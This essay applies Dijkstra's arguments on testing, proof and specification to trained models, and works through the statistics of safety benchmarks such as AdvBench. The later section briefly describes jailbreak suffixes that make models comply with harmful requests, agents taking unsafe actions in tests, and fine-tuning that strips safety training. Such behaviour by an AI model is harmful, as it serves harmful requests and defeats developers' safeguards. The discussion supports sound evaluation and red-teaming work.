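# Dijkstra's arguments about testing, proof and human language for machines, applied to machine learning

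## Dijkstra's three arguments and programs that are trained, not written

Edsger Dijkstra (1930–2002) was a Dutch computer scientist who spent much of his career arguing that programming should be a branch of mathematics. Outside the field, he is best known for his algorithm for finding the shortest route between two places, which navigation systems use. As his former colleague Krzysztof Apt recounts in *The Man Who Carried Computer Science on His Shoulders*, Dijkstra studied physics at Leiden, took a three-week programming course in Cambridge in 1951 and joined the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam as a programmer in 1952. He and Jaap Zonneveld took eight months to write the first ALGOL 60 compiler, a program that translates the ALGOL 60 programming language into machine instructions. It ran on a computer with a memory of 4,096 words. Dijkstra later held chairs at Eindhoven and at the University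 of Texas at Austin. He received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, in 1972.

Dijkstra circulated much of his thinking outside journals. From 1959 he wrote numbered reports marked with his initials, photocopied them himself and posted them to colleagues. Readers call these manuscripts EWDs and cite them by number. The last, EWD1318, dates from April 2002, and the series fills more than 7,700 pages. Apt estimates that Dijkstra sent out about 20 copies of each. The University of Texas at Austin's *E. W. Dijkstra Archive*, which has put over a thousand of the manuscripts online, gives several dozen recipients, whose photocopying brought the circulation of many EWDs into the thousands. Some EWDs contain proofs, and others are travel reports, lectures or rude open letters, which are blunt partly because he sent them out without an editor.

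Dijkstra's arguments grew out of what programmers around 1970 called the software crisis. Large programs arrived late, cost too much and were full of errors. In *The Humble Programmer*, his 1972 Turing Award lecture, Dijkstra blamed the growth in computing power. Computers had become more than a thousand times as powerful, people's ambitions for them had grown in proportion, and programmers now had to build things that nobody had dared to dream of a few years before. He dated the first open admission of the crisis to a NATO conference in Garmisch, Germany, in October 1968.

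In *Dijkstra's Crisis*, the historian Thomas Haigh (2010) argues instead that the phrase came into common use mainly through Dijkstra's lecture, and that the conference was a narrower gathering than its reputation suggests. Of its 53 full participants, 28 had contributed directly to the ALGOL project, and none managed the programming of ordinary business applications. One attendee, J. N. Buxton, remarked that 99 percent of computers worked tolerably well. The people who felt the crisis most were writing operating systems and compilers. Dijkstra therefore formed his views on programs whose purpose somebody could write down. The author of a compiler, for example, has a document that defines the language to be translated.

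In the lecture Dijkstra predicted that before the end of the 1970s programmers would build such systems with a few percent of the labour then needed and almost without bugs. By the end of his life he had given up this timetable but not his view of the problem. In *The end of Computing Science?*, Dijkstra (2000) wrote that the central challenge of computing, "How not to make a mess of it", had not been met.

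### The three arguments

In the 1972 lecture, Dijkstra said that testing can be very effective for showing that a program contains errors but is "hopelessly inadequate" for showing that it contains none. This is mainly because anyone can try only a tiny fraction of the cases that can occur, as he calculated for a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers.

A program is correct or incorrect only relative to a specification, a separate statement of what it must do, so Dijkstra called a program without one "half a conjecture". He thought the programmer's job was to supply the program, the specification and a proof that the program meets the specification. He wanted the program and proof developed together, rather than the proof added afterwards, because asking what a convincing proof would need is a good guide to what the program should look like. In *Computing Science*, Dijkstra (1999) went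 further and described programming as deriving a program from its specification by manipulating symbols.

In *On anthropomorphism in science*, a talk to philosophers in Austin, Dijkstra (1985) argued that describing machines in human terms is a mistake of method. Someone who describes a machine as wanting or talking loses control over which other human connotations come along. Worse, the description invites programmers to put themselves in the machine's place and try to understand a program by imagining its executions step by step, which Dijkstra called operational reasoning. The number of possible executions grows so quickly that the programmer overlooks some of them.

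Dijkstra's three arguments support each other. He argued that testing cannot establish that a program is correct, so he proposed proof instead. A proof requires a specification and a way of thinking about the program text without following every execution. He believed anthropomorphic language destroys this way of thinking.

### What the terms mean for a sorting routine

A routine that sorts a list of whole numbers illustrates the terms. The program is the text of the routine, a set of instructions that a computer can carry out. The specification is a statement, made independently of that text, of what the routine must do. For every finite list, the routine must return the same numbers, each as often as it occurred in the input, in ascending order. Both the numbers and their order must be specified, because a routine that always returned an empty list would still satisfy the requirement of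 ascending order. That requirement alone is a partial specification, an exact statement of only some of the properties a system must have.

Testing means running the sorting routine on chosen inputs and judging the outputs. For example, a tester might give it 3, 1, 2 and check that it returns 1, 2, 3. If the routine's only error is that it drops repeated numbers, it will pass every test on a list without repetitions, no matter how many are run. The list 2, 2, 1 would expose the error, but only if the tester thought to try it. The tester also needs a way to decide whether an output counts as a failure, which software engineers call a test oracle. For sorting, a few lines of code can do this because the specification is exact.

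A tester who looks only at the routine's inputs and outputs treats it as a black box. A formal proof derives by fixed rules that the program meets its specification on every allowed input, which requires looking inside the routine. Suppose the routine goes through the list from left to right and inserts each number at its proper place among the numbers already handled. After each step, the numbers handled so far are in ascending order, and they are the same numbers that stood in those positions at the start. This is true after the first number, and each insertion preserves it. Because the list is finite, the routine eventually handles the last number, and the statement then holds for the whole list.

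This outline of the proof covers lists of every length, including lists with repetitions. In the 1972 lecture, Dijkstra asked for the same two ingredients whenever a programmer writes a loop: a proof that the loop ends, and a relation that stays true after each repetition. Anyone who writes the argument in formal notation can give it to a proof checker, a program that checks every step. The argument is short because a person designed the loop so that a simple statement about it would stay true.

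### How a trained model is made

Developers train a model instead of writing its behaviour instruction by instruction. They choose an architecture, a fixed arrangement of arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers called weights. They also collect training data, the examples the model should fit, and choose a loss, a formula that turns the gap between the model's output and the desired output into a single number. Training is the search for weights that make the loss small.

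The usual method is gradient descent, which a model with one weight can illustrate. Suppose the model multiplies its input by the weight, and the only training example says that the input 2 should give the output 6. If the weight starts at 1, the output is 2, the gap is 4, and the loss, which is the square of the gap here, is 16. Calculus gives the slope, which is how fast the loss changes as the weight changes. The slope is −16, so raising the weight lowers the loss. The training program subtracts a tenth of the slope from the weight, which raises the weight to 2.6. The output is now 5.2 and the loss is 0.64. Another step takes the weight to 2.92 and the loss to about 0.03, and further steps bring the weight as close to 3 as needed.

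A large language model has billions of weights or more, and the same procedure adjusts all of them at once. The training data are mostly text. For each passage, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that came next. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. In later stages, developers often use a reward, a score for a whole answer that may come from people, another model or an automatic check. The training program then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

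Much of a machine learning system is as exact as Dijkstra could have wanted. People write the training code, the code that runs the finished model and the formula for the loss in the ordinary way. One could specify the matrix multiplication routine and prove it correct. The weights are also exact once training ends.

Nobody has written down how the model should behave on new inputs, and the loss does not specify it either. In the small example, a model that multiplies its input by 3 has a loss of zero, and so does a model with a different formula, which adds 4. Given the input 10, the first returns 30 and the second 14, and the training example gives no reason to prefer either. A second example would rule out at least one of them, but infinitely many formulas would still fit both examples and disagree elsewhere. Developers rely on the trained model to behave sensibly on inputs outside its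 examples, and in practice it very often does, but a proof that the training code computes and reduces the loss as intended would not show that the model will do so.

The inside of the model is also harder to use than the inside of the sorting routine. The Clean Code Blog (2017) describes a neural network, the kind of architecture behind nearly all current models, as in effect building a finite state machine, a set of states with rules for moving between them. No one could point to that machine in the computer's memory, because it is spread across the coefficients and connections in a form that is very hard to decode. The proof for the sorting routine relied on a statement about a loop, but weights come with no such statement, so anyone who wants one has to find it after training.

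These two difficulties are separate. If someone trained a network to sort lists, its weights might be unreadable, but the specification of sorting would still apply to it exactly. A specification is missing when developers train a model for a task that nobody has managed to define, and such tasks are a large part of why developers train models.

Matt Welsh, a computer scientist who argued in 2023 that trained systems would replace most written programs, observes in Communications of the ACM's *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding* that no one, not even a roomful of Turing Award winners, could write down the program for summarising an article, yet people have language models do it every day. Dijkstra would have asked about the specification rather than the program. A task can have an exact specification even when nobody has a practical program that meets it, as perfect chess does with "a move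 that forces a win, if there is one". Summarising lacks the specification as well. A simple program can check that a summary stays under 100 words and contains no figure absent from the article, but a useless summary can pass both checks, and no one has an exact statement of what good summaries have in common.

The problem of missing specifications predates machine learning. In *Can computing science save the computer industry?* Dijkstra complained that manufacturers traditionally produced a full functional specification months or years after the product, "if at all". He saw this as a failure of discipline, because the industry had not kept its products simple enough to describe. Discipline would probably not be enough to produce a full specification of summarising.

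### What Dijkstra wrote about artificial intelligence

Dijkstra's most direct statement on the subject is EWD778, *A somewhat open letter to Nils J. Nilsson*, from February 1981 (Dijkstra, 1981). Nilsson, an AI researcher, had asked for his opinion, and Dijkstra replied in less than two pages. He considered automatic theorem proving, the search for mathematical proofs by computer, a respectable branch of AI. In his view, the effort had been honest, a finished formal proof was a solid result, and the work had shown mathematicians how informal most of their own arguments were. He added that this was about the best he could say. He called work on recognition problems and on playing games "absolutely irrelevant".

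He dismissed AI on the narrow ground that, he wrote, it had not revealed better ways of using our own minds, and he did not count recognition and games as doing so. He was judging what the work taught people, and he offered no opinion on whether a machine would one day recognise faces or win at Go. His objection to heuristics, the rules of thumb that guide a program's search for a solution, is closer to present practice. He objected that researchers judged heuristics by how well they happened to work, which made the pursuit of better ones "an opportunistic game", and he saw no reason to expect it would ever converge. Developers of trained models also choose methods largely by results. He ended by declining to count AI, "in all its softness", as part of computing science.

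He had formed at least some of this view five months earlier at a seminar on AI in Newcastle, which he attended partly because, he admitted, he did not know the subject. In *Trip report E.W.Dijkstra, Newcastle-upon-Tyne, 1-5 Sep. 1980*, Dijkstra (1980) rated theorem proving and program manipulation as sound science, practical robotics as sound engineering, and the rest as neither. He noted cheerfully that the seminar had confirmed all his prejudices. The only talk on learning that he described was by Patrick Winston of MIT, and it made him glad to miss Winston's second lecture.

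Dijkstra appears to have written nothing about neural networks, although the idea was available to him. According to *A Personal Revisitation of Neural Nets*, McCulloch and Pitts published the first paper on the subject in May 1943, when Dijkstra was still at school. It was therefore later writers who applied his arguments to trained models, and they cannot claim his authority for their conclusions.

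## The 27-bit multiplier: why testing cannot show that a mechanism is correct

Dijkstra's best-known sentence about testing follows from a calculation about a multiplication circuit. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (EWD249, dated August 1969), Dijkstra (1970) asked how anyone could know that the circuit worked. It was part of a computer his university had installed, and according to the documentation it multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. A bit is a binary digit, so 27 bits can represent about 134 million different numbers. The computer was almost certainly the Electrologica X8, the 27-bit Dutch machine whose operating system Dijkstra described in *The structure of the THE-multiprogramming system* (1968).

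### Trying every case

The circuit has an exact specification, which is to return the product of every pair of factors. The number of pairs is finite, so a tester could in principle try them all. Each factor has 2^27 possible values, so there are 2^54 pairs, or about 1.8 × 10^16. Dijkstra put the time for one multiplication at some tens of microseconds. At 20 microseconds each, the full test would take about 11,400 years. In EWD303, *On the reliability of programs*, he assumed a slower rate of 2^14 multiplications a second, so the test would take 2^40 seconds, which he rounded to 30,000 years.

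A modern processor can do about a billion multiplications a second. At that rate the test takes 208 days, and a thousand processors sharing the work would finish in five hours. Dijkstra's statement that a full test of this circuit was out of the question is therefore out of date. But modern processors also multiply larger numbers:

| Size of each factor | Pairs to test | At 20 microseconds each | At a billion a second |
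|---|---|---|---|
| 27 bits | 1.8 × 10^16 | 11,400 years | 208 days |
| 32 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 11.7 million years | 585 years |
| 64 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 2 × 10^26 years | 10^22 years |

These times leave out the work of checking each product, which needs a second, trusted way of multiplying. The modern processor is 20,000 times as fast as Dijkstra's, but each extra bit on both factors multiplies the number of pairs by four, so in the same time it can test all pairs of factors that are only about seven bits longer. A million machines, each a thousand times as fast as today's, would still need about 10^13 years for 64-bit factors, several hundred times the age of the universe.

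Computers are now fast enough to test a function of one 32-bit number on all of its roughly 4.3 billion possible inputs in seconds or minutes. For such functions, Dijkstra's "naive answer" of trying everything has become good practice. *Inexactness and Correction of Floating-Point Reciprocal, Division and Square Root* (2024) reports a complete test covering every number between 1 and 2 in the common 32-bit format, each with up to eight different starting errors, or some 67 million cases. *RLIBM-ALL* (2021) reports a larger test of a library of mathematical functions, on every input in 161 number formats of up to 32 bits, under all five standard rounding rules. It also reports that widely used libraries round some results wrongly.

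### Why every product has to be right

Even if the university's machine had done nothing but multiply for ten years, it would have performed only about one in 1,100 of the 2^54 possible multiplications. Dijkstra argued that every product must still be right, because nobody knows in advance which ones will be needed. A programmer who writes "a times b" reasons about the product of two variables and deliberately ignores their values, which is possible only if the multiplier is correct for every pair of values. If the circuit failed for certain pairs, the programmer would have to show, for every multiplication in every program, that the variables never took those values.

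Dijkstra argued that as long as the circuit is a black box, a tester who cannot try every pair of numbers can only try a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical cases. Suppose a tester has tried a billion pairs and found every product right. A second circuit that behaves identically, except that it returns a wrong product for one pair outside the sample, would have passed the same tests. The tester therefore cannot tell from the results which of the two circuits was tested. The tester may have excellent reasons to think that no engineer would build the second one, but those reasons come from knowing how people build circuits.

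Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, later provided a real example. It divided by repeatedly looking up the next digit of the answer in a table of 2,048 entries, five of which held a 0 instead of a 2. The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt (2005) calculated in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* that about one random division in nine billion hit the fault. A tester who tried a billion random pairs would have had roughly one chance in ten of seeing it. The faulty cases also formed a class in Dijkstra's sense. An error could occur only if the divisor, once the chip had scaled it to lie between 1 and 2, was just below one of five values.

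Thomas Nicely, a mathematician who was adding up reciprocals of prime numbers, noticed wrong results in 1994 and made the fault public. According to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), Intel's own testers had found it a few months earlier, after the chip had gone on sale. The company called it "an extremely minor technical problem" and eventually spent $475 million replacing the chips. Dijkstra had complained about this attitude in 1970, in EWD288, *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition*. He wrote that everyone accepts that a single counterexample refutes a mathematical conjecture, yet a programmer whose program fails will plead that it was only a very special case.

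### Looking inside the mechanism

Dijkstra concluded that we can show a mechanism is correct only by using its internal structure. Suppose a 27-bit multiplier works as people do on paper, by adding shifted copies of one factor, and builds each addition from one-bit adders. A one-bit adder takes three bits (two digits and a carry), so it has eight possible inputs. The multiplier needs about 700 of these adders, so a tester could try every input on every adder in fewer than 6,000 tests, whereas trying every pair of factors would take 1.8 × 10^16. If each adder is correct and the wiring follows the design, then every sum of shifted copies is correct, and so is every product.

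Dijkstra had already recommended this combination in his 1968 paper on the operating system. He wrote that nobody can decide which test cases are relevant while the mechanism is a black box, so the designer should build it so that the relevant cases are few enough to try them all. His group tested the system layer by layer and found only trivial coding errors, about one for every 500 instructions. He admitted that writing the test programs had been a major intellectual effort, because the group had to convince itself that it had overlooked no relevant state. By 1970 he had gone further, writing in EWD288 that there were strong indications that reasoning could eventually reduce the number of tests a program needs to zero.

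The reasoning itself has to stay manageable, and this too depends on structure. In EWD268, *Structured programming*, Dijkstra considered a program of N steps in a row, each of which does one of two things depending on a condition. Such a program has 2^N routes, and following each one separately takes N × 2^N steps of reasoning. It is quicker to work out first what each program step achieves, whichever branch it takes. That takes two steps of reasoning for each program step and N more to combine the results, or 3N in all. For a program of 20 steps, the first method takes about 21 million steps of reasoning and the second takes 60. The historian Edgar Daylight calls this second approach a grey-box view, because the reader looks inside each part once and then deliberately forgets the details.

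Reasoning about structure can also go wrong, as it did with the Pentium. Pratt points out that engineers who believed the five table entries were unreachable would have seen no reason to test them. Intel blamed a faulty script for the missing entries. For *Intel's $475 million error*, Ken Shirriff read the table off the chip under a microscope. He found that 16 entries were missing, 11 of them harmlessly, and traced the gap to a mathematical mistake in the table's definition. Pratt had suspected something similar, and concluded that a proof checked only by hand can do harm by making a machine-checked one seem unnecessary.

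### Many parts, each almost certainly right

The multiplier is one component among a great many. If each part of a program has probability p of being correct and the program has N parts, Dijkstra estimated the probability P that the whole program is correct as

P = p^N.

With 1,000 parts that are each 99 percent certain to be correct, P is about one in 23,000. P rises to 37 percent if p is 99.9 percent, and to 90 percent if p is 99.99 percent. But with 10,000 parts, even a p of 99.99 percent gives a P of only 37 percent. Grouping the parts into larger components does not help, as Dijkstra noted in EWD268, because two halves that are each correct with probability p^(N/2) are both correct with probability p^N.

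The formula assumes that the parts are right or wrong independently of each other. If one misunderstanding tends to spoil many parts at once, the chance that all of them are right is higher than p^N for the same p. The formula also ignores mistakes in joining correct parts, which make the whole program less likely to be right. *The reliability problem in a nutshell*, also by Daylight, presents the formula as a bound for parts that can interact freely, but multiplying the probabilities depends on independence and would be valid even for parts that never interact. The formula is best read as a rough argument that a programmer needs far more confidence in each part of a large program than sampling that part's behaviour can give.

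### How the sentence spread

Dijkstra ended the section on the multiplier with the famous corollary that program testing "can be used to show the presence of bugs ..." The same words appear in EWD268, also from August 1969, where he further concluded that a proof of correctness should depend only on the program text.

He took EWD268 to a NATO conference on software engineering near Rome that October. *Software Engineering Techniques* (Buxton and Randell, 1970) records the discussion. The British computer scientist Tony Hoare said it was easy to prove that exhaustive testing, and even sampling, was futile. He wanted tests to establish the starting points of an inductive proof, which would extend the result to all other data. Alan Perlis, the first winner of the Turing Award, disagreed. He thought much of the complexity of programs was spurious, and said that a number of properly studied test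 cases would be enough, if one could find the right ones. Dijkstra answered with a shorter version of his argument: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs."

Perlis and Hoare disagreed less than they seemed to. To know that the test cases are the right ones, a tester needs a reason why success on them guarantees success elsewhere, and that reason is most of Hoare's proof. Peter Lucas then described an error in how an IBM compiler allocated memory, which both the compiler's developers and the product tests had missed. An attempt at proof revealed it.

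Dijkstra kept rewording the sentence, and in later versions he gave testing more credit as a way of finding errors. He wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs "very efficiently" in EWD288 and "very effectively" in EWD303. In both he called sampling "hopelessly inadequate", a phrase he applied to testing in general in his 1972 Turing lecture. In EWD249 the sentence is a corollary of an argument about mechanisms that have far too many inputs to try and are judged from outside. People have also quoted it without that argument, and its "never" then makes it sound like a law about all testing.

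### What the sentence rules out

A program is correct only if it gives the right output for every allowed input. One failed test shows that it is incorrect, provided that the tester has judged the output correctly. A successful test shows that the program works for one input, and a million successful tests show that it works for at most a million inputs. If any allowed inputs remain untested, the tests alone do not prove that the program is correct.

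In *Seven Principles of Software Testing*, Bertrand Meyer compares this asymmetry to the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science, in which observations can falsify a general theory but never prove it. Meyer doubts that Dijkstra meant his sentence as an advertisement for testing, but considers it the best one testing could have, because everyone involved in a program has an interest in a technique that finds its faults. He therefore defines testing as trying to make a program fail.

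The software writer Hillel Wayne, in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, describes cases where Dijkstra's "never" is too strong. If a function has a finite set of inputs, testing all of them proves it correct. Even when the inputs are infinite, tests prove the absence of bugs for the inputs tested, which is sometimes enough. Wayne's example is a function that works for every date within 10,000 years of today, about 7.3 million dates, which a computer can test very quickly. He adds that this may not satisfy a security engineer, since an attacker could supply a date outside the range. Tests can also complete a proof. If someone proves that a function is either correct for every input in a group or wrong for every input in it, one test per group is enough. The one-bit adders above combine proof and testing in this way.

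The first two qualifications assume that the mechanism always gives the same output for the same input. A program whose output also depends on earlier inputs or the timing of signals may pass a test today and fail on the same input tomorrow. Its tester has to count the possible histories of inputs and timing as well as the inputs themselves. In a Communications of the ACM article, Meyer describes model checking as one way to reduce the number of cases. A tool examines every case of a simplified version of the program. If it finds an error, someone still has to establish whether the original program has it too.

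Wayne also thinks it unreasonable to conclude that testing is inferior to proof. A little testing may find a real bug, while an unfinished proof often yields only a warning of a possible bug, which people tend to ignore.

Dijkstra argued that testing cannot show that a mechanism never fails. His argument does not address how often a mechanism fails, which tests can help estimate if their inputs resemble those that will occur in use. At Rome, a participant named Llewellyn asked how often such obscure errors turned up in practice. Lucas answered that nobody knew, because a compiler's author cannot foresee what all its users will do.

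Intel estimated that an average user would encounter the Pentium's division error once in 27,000 years. Pratt tried other inputs. When he started from 1 and applied the four basic arithmetic operations at random to the results, an error appeared every few minutes. When he subtracted one millionth from whole numbers below 100 before dividing them, about one division in 400 was wrong by at least one part in a million. A failure rate for the chip therefore means little unless we know what numbers its users divide.

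## A safety benchmark for a language model: what passing it shows

A language model's failure rate depends on what people ask it, just as the Pentium's depended on which numbers people divided. Developers try to measure part of that rate with safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a way of scoring the answers. AdvBench, one of the most widely cited, is a list of 520 requests for harmful text or for help with harmful acts. Suppose a developer gives all 520 to a new model, collects one answer to each, and finds none of the answers harmful.

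As a test of correctness, the benchmark covers almost none of the possible prompts. If a model distinguishes 100,000 text fragments, there are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 fragments, compared with 1.8 × 10^16 pairs of factors for Dijkstra's multiplier. The result doesn't fully establish how the model will answer even the 520 prompts that the developer tried, because the software that runs a language model usually picks each fragment of the answer at random, using the probabilities the model has computed. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal in one run and a harmful answer in another.

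Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, takes an example from the document Anthropic published with Claude 2 in 2023. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and found four prompts that drew an answer worse than a standard refusal. For one of the four, the model went wrong in only about half of its answers, so a tester who collected one answer per prompt would have had a roughly even chance of missing that failure.

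The developer can still ask how often the model fails, which is a question for statistics.

### The rule of three

Suppose that each test is an independent draw and that every draw has the same probability p of producing a harmful answer. The probability that n tests produce no harmful answer is then (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a clean result would be surprising. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have had a probability of only 5 percent:

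(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur traces it to a 1983 medical journal article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand about what a doctor may conclude from a small trial without complications. For 520 prompts the rule gives 0.58 percent, and the exact equation gives 0.57 percent, or about one in 174.

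The 95 percent in "95 percent upper bound" describes how reliable the method is. If a model's failure rate is above 0.57 percent, a test of this size has less than a 5 percent chance of finding no failures. This does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that this model's failure rate is below 0.57 percent, because that probability also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before the test. The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero.

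A bound of one in 174 is weak assurance for a product that many people use. A model that failed at that rate would give about 5,700 harmful answers per million requests of this kind. The bound shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of tests, so to lower it to one in a million, a developer would need three million answers with no harmful one among them.

### How far a clean result should shift an opinion

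An upper bound tells the developer which failure rates the result makes implausible. Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, asks how strongly the result favours one rate over another. Suppose the model's failure rate is either 0.1 percent or half that, 0.05 percent. A model with the higher rate would pass all 520 tests with a probability of 59.4 percent, and a model with the lower rate with a probability of 77.1 percent. Dividing the first number by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result:

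(0.999 / 0.9995)^520 ≈ 0.77

Someone who sees this result should multiply their odds in favour of the higher rate by the likelihood ratio. If they thought the two rates equally likely beforehand, they should now give the higher one a probability of about 44 percent instead of 50, so the developer has learned very little from 520 clean answers.

If the two candidate rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent, the same clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.07, and a probability of 50 percent for the higher rate falls to about 7 percent. AdvBench is therefore quite informative about failures that happen once in a hundred requests. Kaur's calculations show how quickly this changes as failures become rarer:

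| True failure rate | Probability of passing all 520 prompts | Prompts needed to bring that probability below 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.5 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 59.4 percent | 2,995 |
| 0.01 percent | 94.9 percent | 29,956 |
| 0.001 percent | 99.5 percent | 299,572 |

Kaur uses the likelihood ratio to work out where benchmarks stop being useful. For a clean result to at least halve the odds of a failure rate p against a rate half as large, the developer needs about 1.39/p prompts. Kaur takes 100,000 independent tests as the most that is feasible, so a benchmark can meet even this modest standard only if p is above about 1.4 in 100,000.

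The limit of 100,000 tests assumes a certain budget. A developer who generates prompts automatically might run ten times as many, which would lower the boundary tenfold. But failure rates below the boundary can still matter a great deal. A service that answered a hundred million requests a day and failed once in 100,000 would fail a thousand times a day. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with making biological weapons, lies below the boundary, because nobody has measured those rates well.

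A single failure proves that a program is incorrect, but it can be evidence for the lower of two possible failure rates. If a model fails on either 1 percent or 0.5 percent of requests, one failure in 520 tests favors the lower rate by a factor of about seven, because the higher rate would produce about five failures on average. With 520 tests and one rate double the other, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result only when the higher rate is below about 0.13 percent.

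Developers often want to show that a new model is safer than the last one, which takes even more data. They would need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, they would detect it less than a quarter of the time.

### Prompts in the test and prompts in use

Kaur sets three conditions for drawing conclusions from a benchmark. There must be enough tests, the test prompts must represent the prompts that the model will receive in use, and success must extend beyond the particular wordings in the test. The rule of three assumes that the last two conditions hold.

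The upper bound also assumes that the tests are independent, which benchmark prompts rarely are. They are often variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With ten prompts per template and a ρ of only 0.1, the 520 prompts count as about 274 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 1.1 percent.

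To see how well benchmarks represent ordinary use, Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a scale of textual similarity, benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other and about 0.06 against the real requests. This gap is expected, since few people ask a chatbot for help with crimes. Benchmark designers want prompts that resemble real attacks, and Kaur concedes that theirs may, but nobody can check because no large public collection of real attacks exists. Until someone shows that the prompts resemble real attacks, a clean result on AdvBench bounds the failure rate only on prompts like AdvBench's.

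The condition on wording fails. Zou and colleagues published AdvBench in 2023 together with an automated search for strings of characters that make a model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. The same strings worked on several models. A model can therefore refuse all 520 requests as written and still answer many of them when such a string is added.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, measured a similar gap for agents, language models that act through software tools such as email or bank transfers. They turned the test cases from three safety benchmarks into short rules about what the agent must or must not do, and added these rules to the agent's instructions until it passed the benchmark cases. Then they had a language model write new cases for the same tools, with users who were vague or in a hurry rather than malicious. More than 20 percent of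 the new cases still led to unsafe actions. This shows that an agent can pass every case in a benchmark and still fail on many cases of the same general kind. The figure is not a failure rate in ordinary use, because the new cases were meant to provoke failures and another model judged the results.

### Too many paths and too many hours

Some writers doubt that failure rates can support a safety claim at all. Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue this about language models in *Security practices in AI development*, taking their argument from a 2019 paper by Symons and Horner on conventional software. Symons and Horner observed that even with simple program logic, the number of execution paths grows exponentially with the program's length, a problem they called the "path-complexity catastrophe". Nobody can test all the paths, even by sharing the work among many computers. A tester who infers the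 program's reliability from the tested paths has to assume something about how errors are distributed over the rest, and that distribution is unknown.

Spelda and Stritecky apply this to red teaming, in which people or other models try to provoke a language model into harmful behaviour. Developers then retrain the model on the prompts that succeeded and repeat the process. They think this can improve a product but cannot guarantee that the model will always behave acceptably in the future.

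The first half of the argument, Dijkstra's point that a program with N two-way choices has 2^N possible paths, fits a language model only loosely. Most models perform nearly the same sequence of multiplications and additions to compute the next token, whatever the prompt. There are too many possible prompts and answers to test them all, just as there were too many possible factors for the multiplier. The point about paths fits agents better, since each result from a tool can send the agent down a different path.

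The second half, about the unknown distribution of errors, does not account for random sampling. A pollster who draws voters at random does not need to know where a party's supporters live. Likewise, the rule of three holds wherever the failures lie, if the tests are random draws from actual use. But nobody can draw at random from the requests people will make next year, or from attacks not yet invented. Spelda and Stritecky's conclusion therefore stands, but more because the tests are unrepresentative than because of the number of paths.

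Customers can often train a language model further after its developer has tested it, so the program in use may no longer be the one that passed the benchmark. This problem did not arise with the multiplier. Fewer than 100 examples can be enough to undo a model's safety training, and even harmless examples can weaken it.

Even representative tests can take too long to show that software is extremely reliable. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered software for uses such as flight control, where engineers want fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, a tester would need three billion hours of operation without a failure to show this, which would take about 340,000 years with one copy of the software, or 340 years with a thousand copies running at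 once.

Butler and Finelli also examined a popular method for avoiding the problem, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, the chance that two fail together is tiny. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, and showing that the versions fail independently to the necessary precision would take as much testing as before. They concluded that testing cannot measure reliability at this level, however the software is built.

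### The case for measuring failure rates

Few uses of language models need a failure rate of one in a billion. Engineers routinely build acceptable systems from parts that sometimes fail, but to do so they need to know how often each part fails. Dijkstra wanted every product of the multiplier to be right because programmers rely on multiplication without checking it. Someone who reads a model's draft of a letter before sending it can tolerate an occasional bad draft. An agent that takes a hundred steps without supervision needs a more reliable model. If each step independently had a 0.57 percent chance of going wrong, at least one step would go wrong in 44 percent of runs.

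Kaur defends benchmarks on these grounds and calls the growing view that they are worthless an overcorrection. Kaur compares them to early drug trials, which were too small to reveal rare harms, as the thalidomide disaster showed. In response, regulators kept using trials but required larger ones, with conclusions in proportion to their size.

The same arithmetic can turn a judgement about risk into a number of tests. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds. A clean result then has to shift the odds by a factor of 100, which takes 915 prompts if the higher failure rate is 1 percent and about 92,000 if it is 0.01 percent. People can make such calculations only if developers publish the number of failures and the number of tests. In nine public documents on leading models, Kaur found only one measurement of a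 harm rate that gave both numbers exactly.

Better tests can also achieve more than longer ones. If a red-team campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models but only 10 percent of acceptable ones, a failed campaign lowers the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of nine. Lowering the odds that much with ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them without a failure, when the question is whether the failure rate is 0.1 or 0.05 percent. Kaur uses these success rates as illustrations. To measure the rate for unsafe models, a developer has to run the campaign against a model known to be unsafe, and few developers report having done so. If a campaign succeeds equally often against unsafe and acceptable models, its failure gives no evidence that a model is safe, however skilled the attackers are.

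Testers can also forecast rare failures by extrapolating from a small set of prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimated the probability that a model would give a particular kind of harmful response to each prompt. A prompt with a probability of one in 10,000 will almost certainly look safe in a single test, yet it is riskier than a prompt with a probability of one in a billion. They found that the highest probability in a set of prompts rises predictably as the set grows. This let them forecast the highest probability in sets up to a thousand times as large, for behaviours that included giving instructions for dangerous chemicals.

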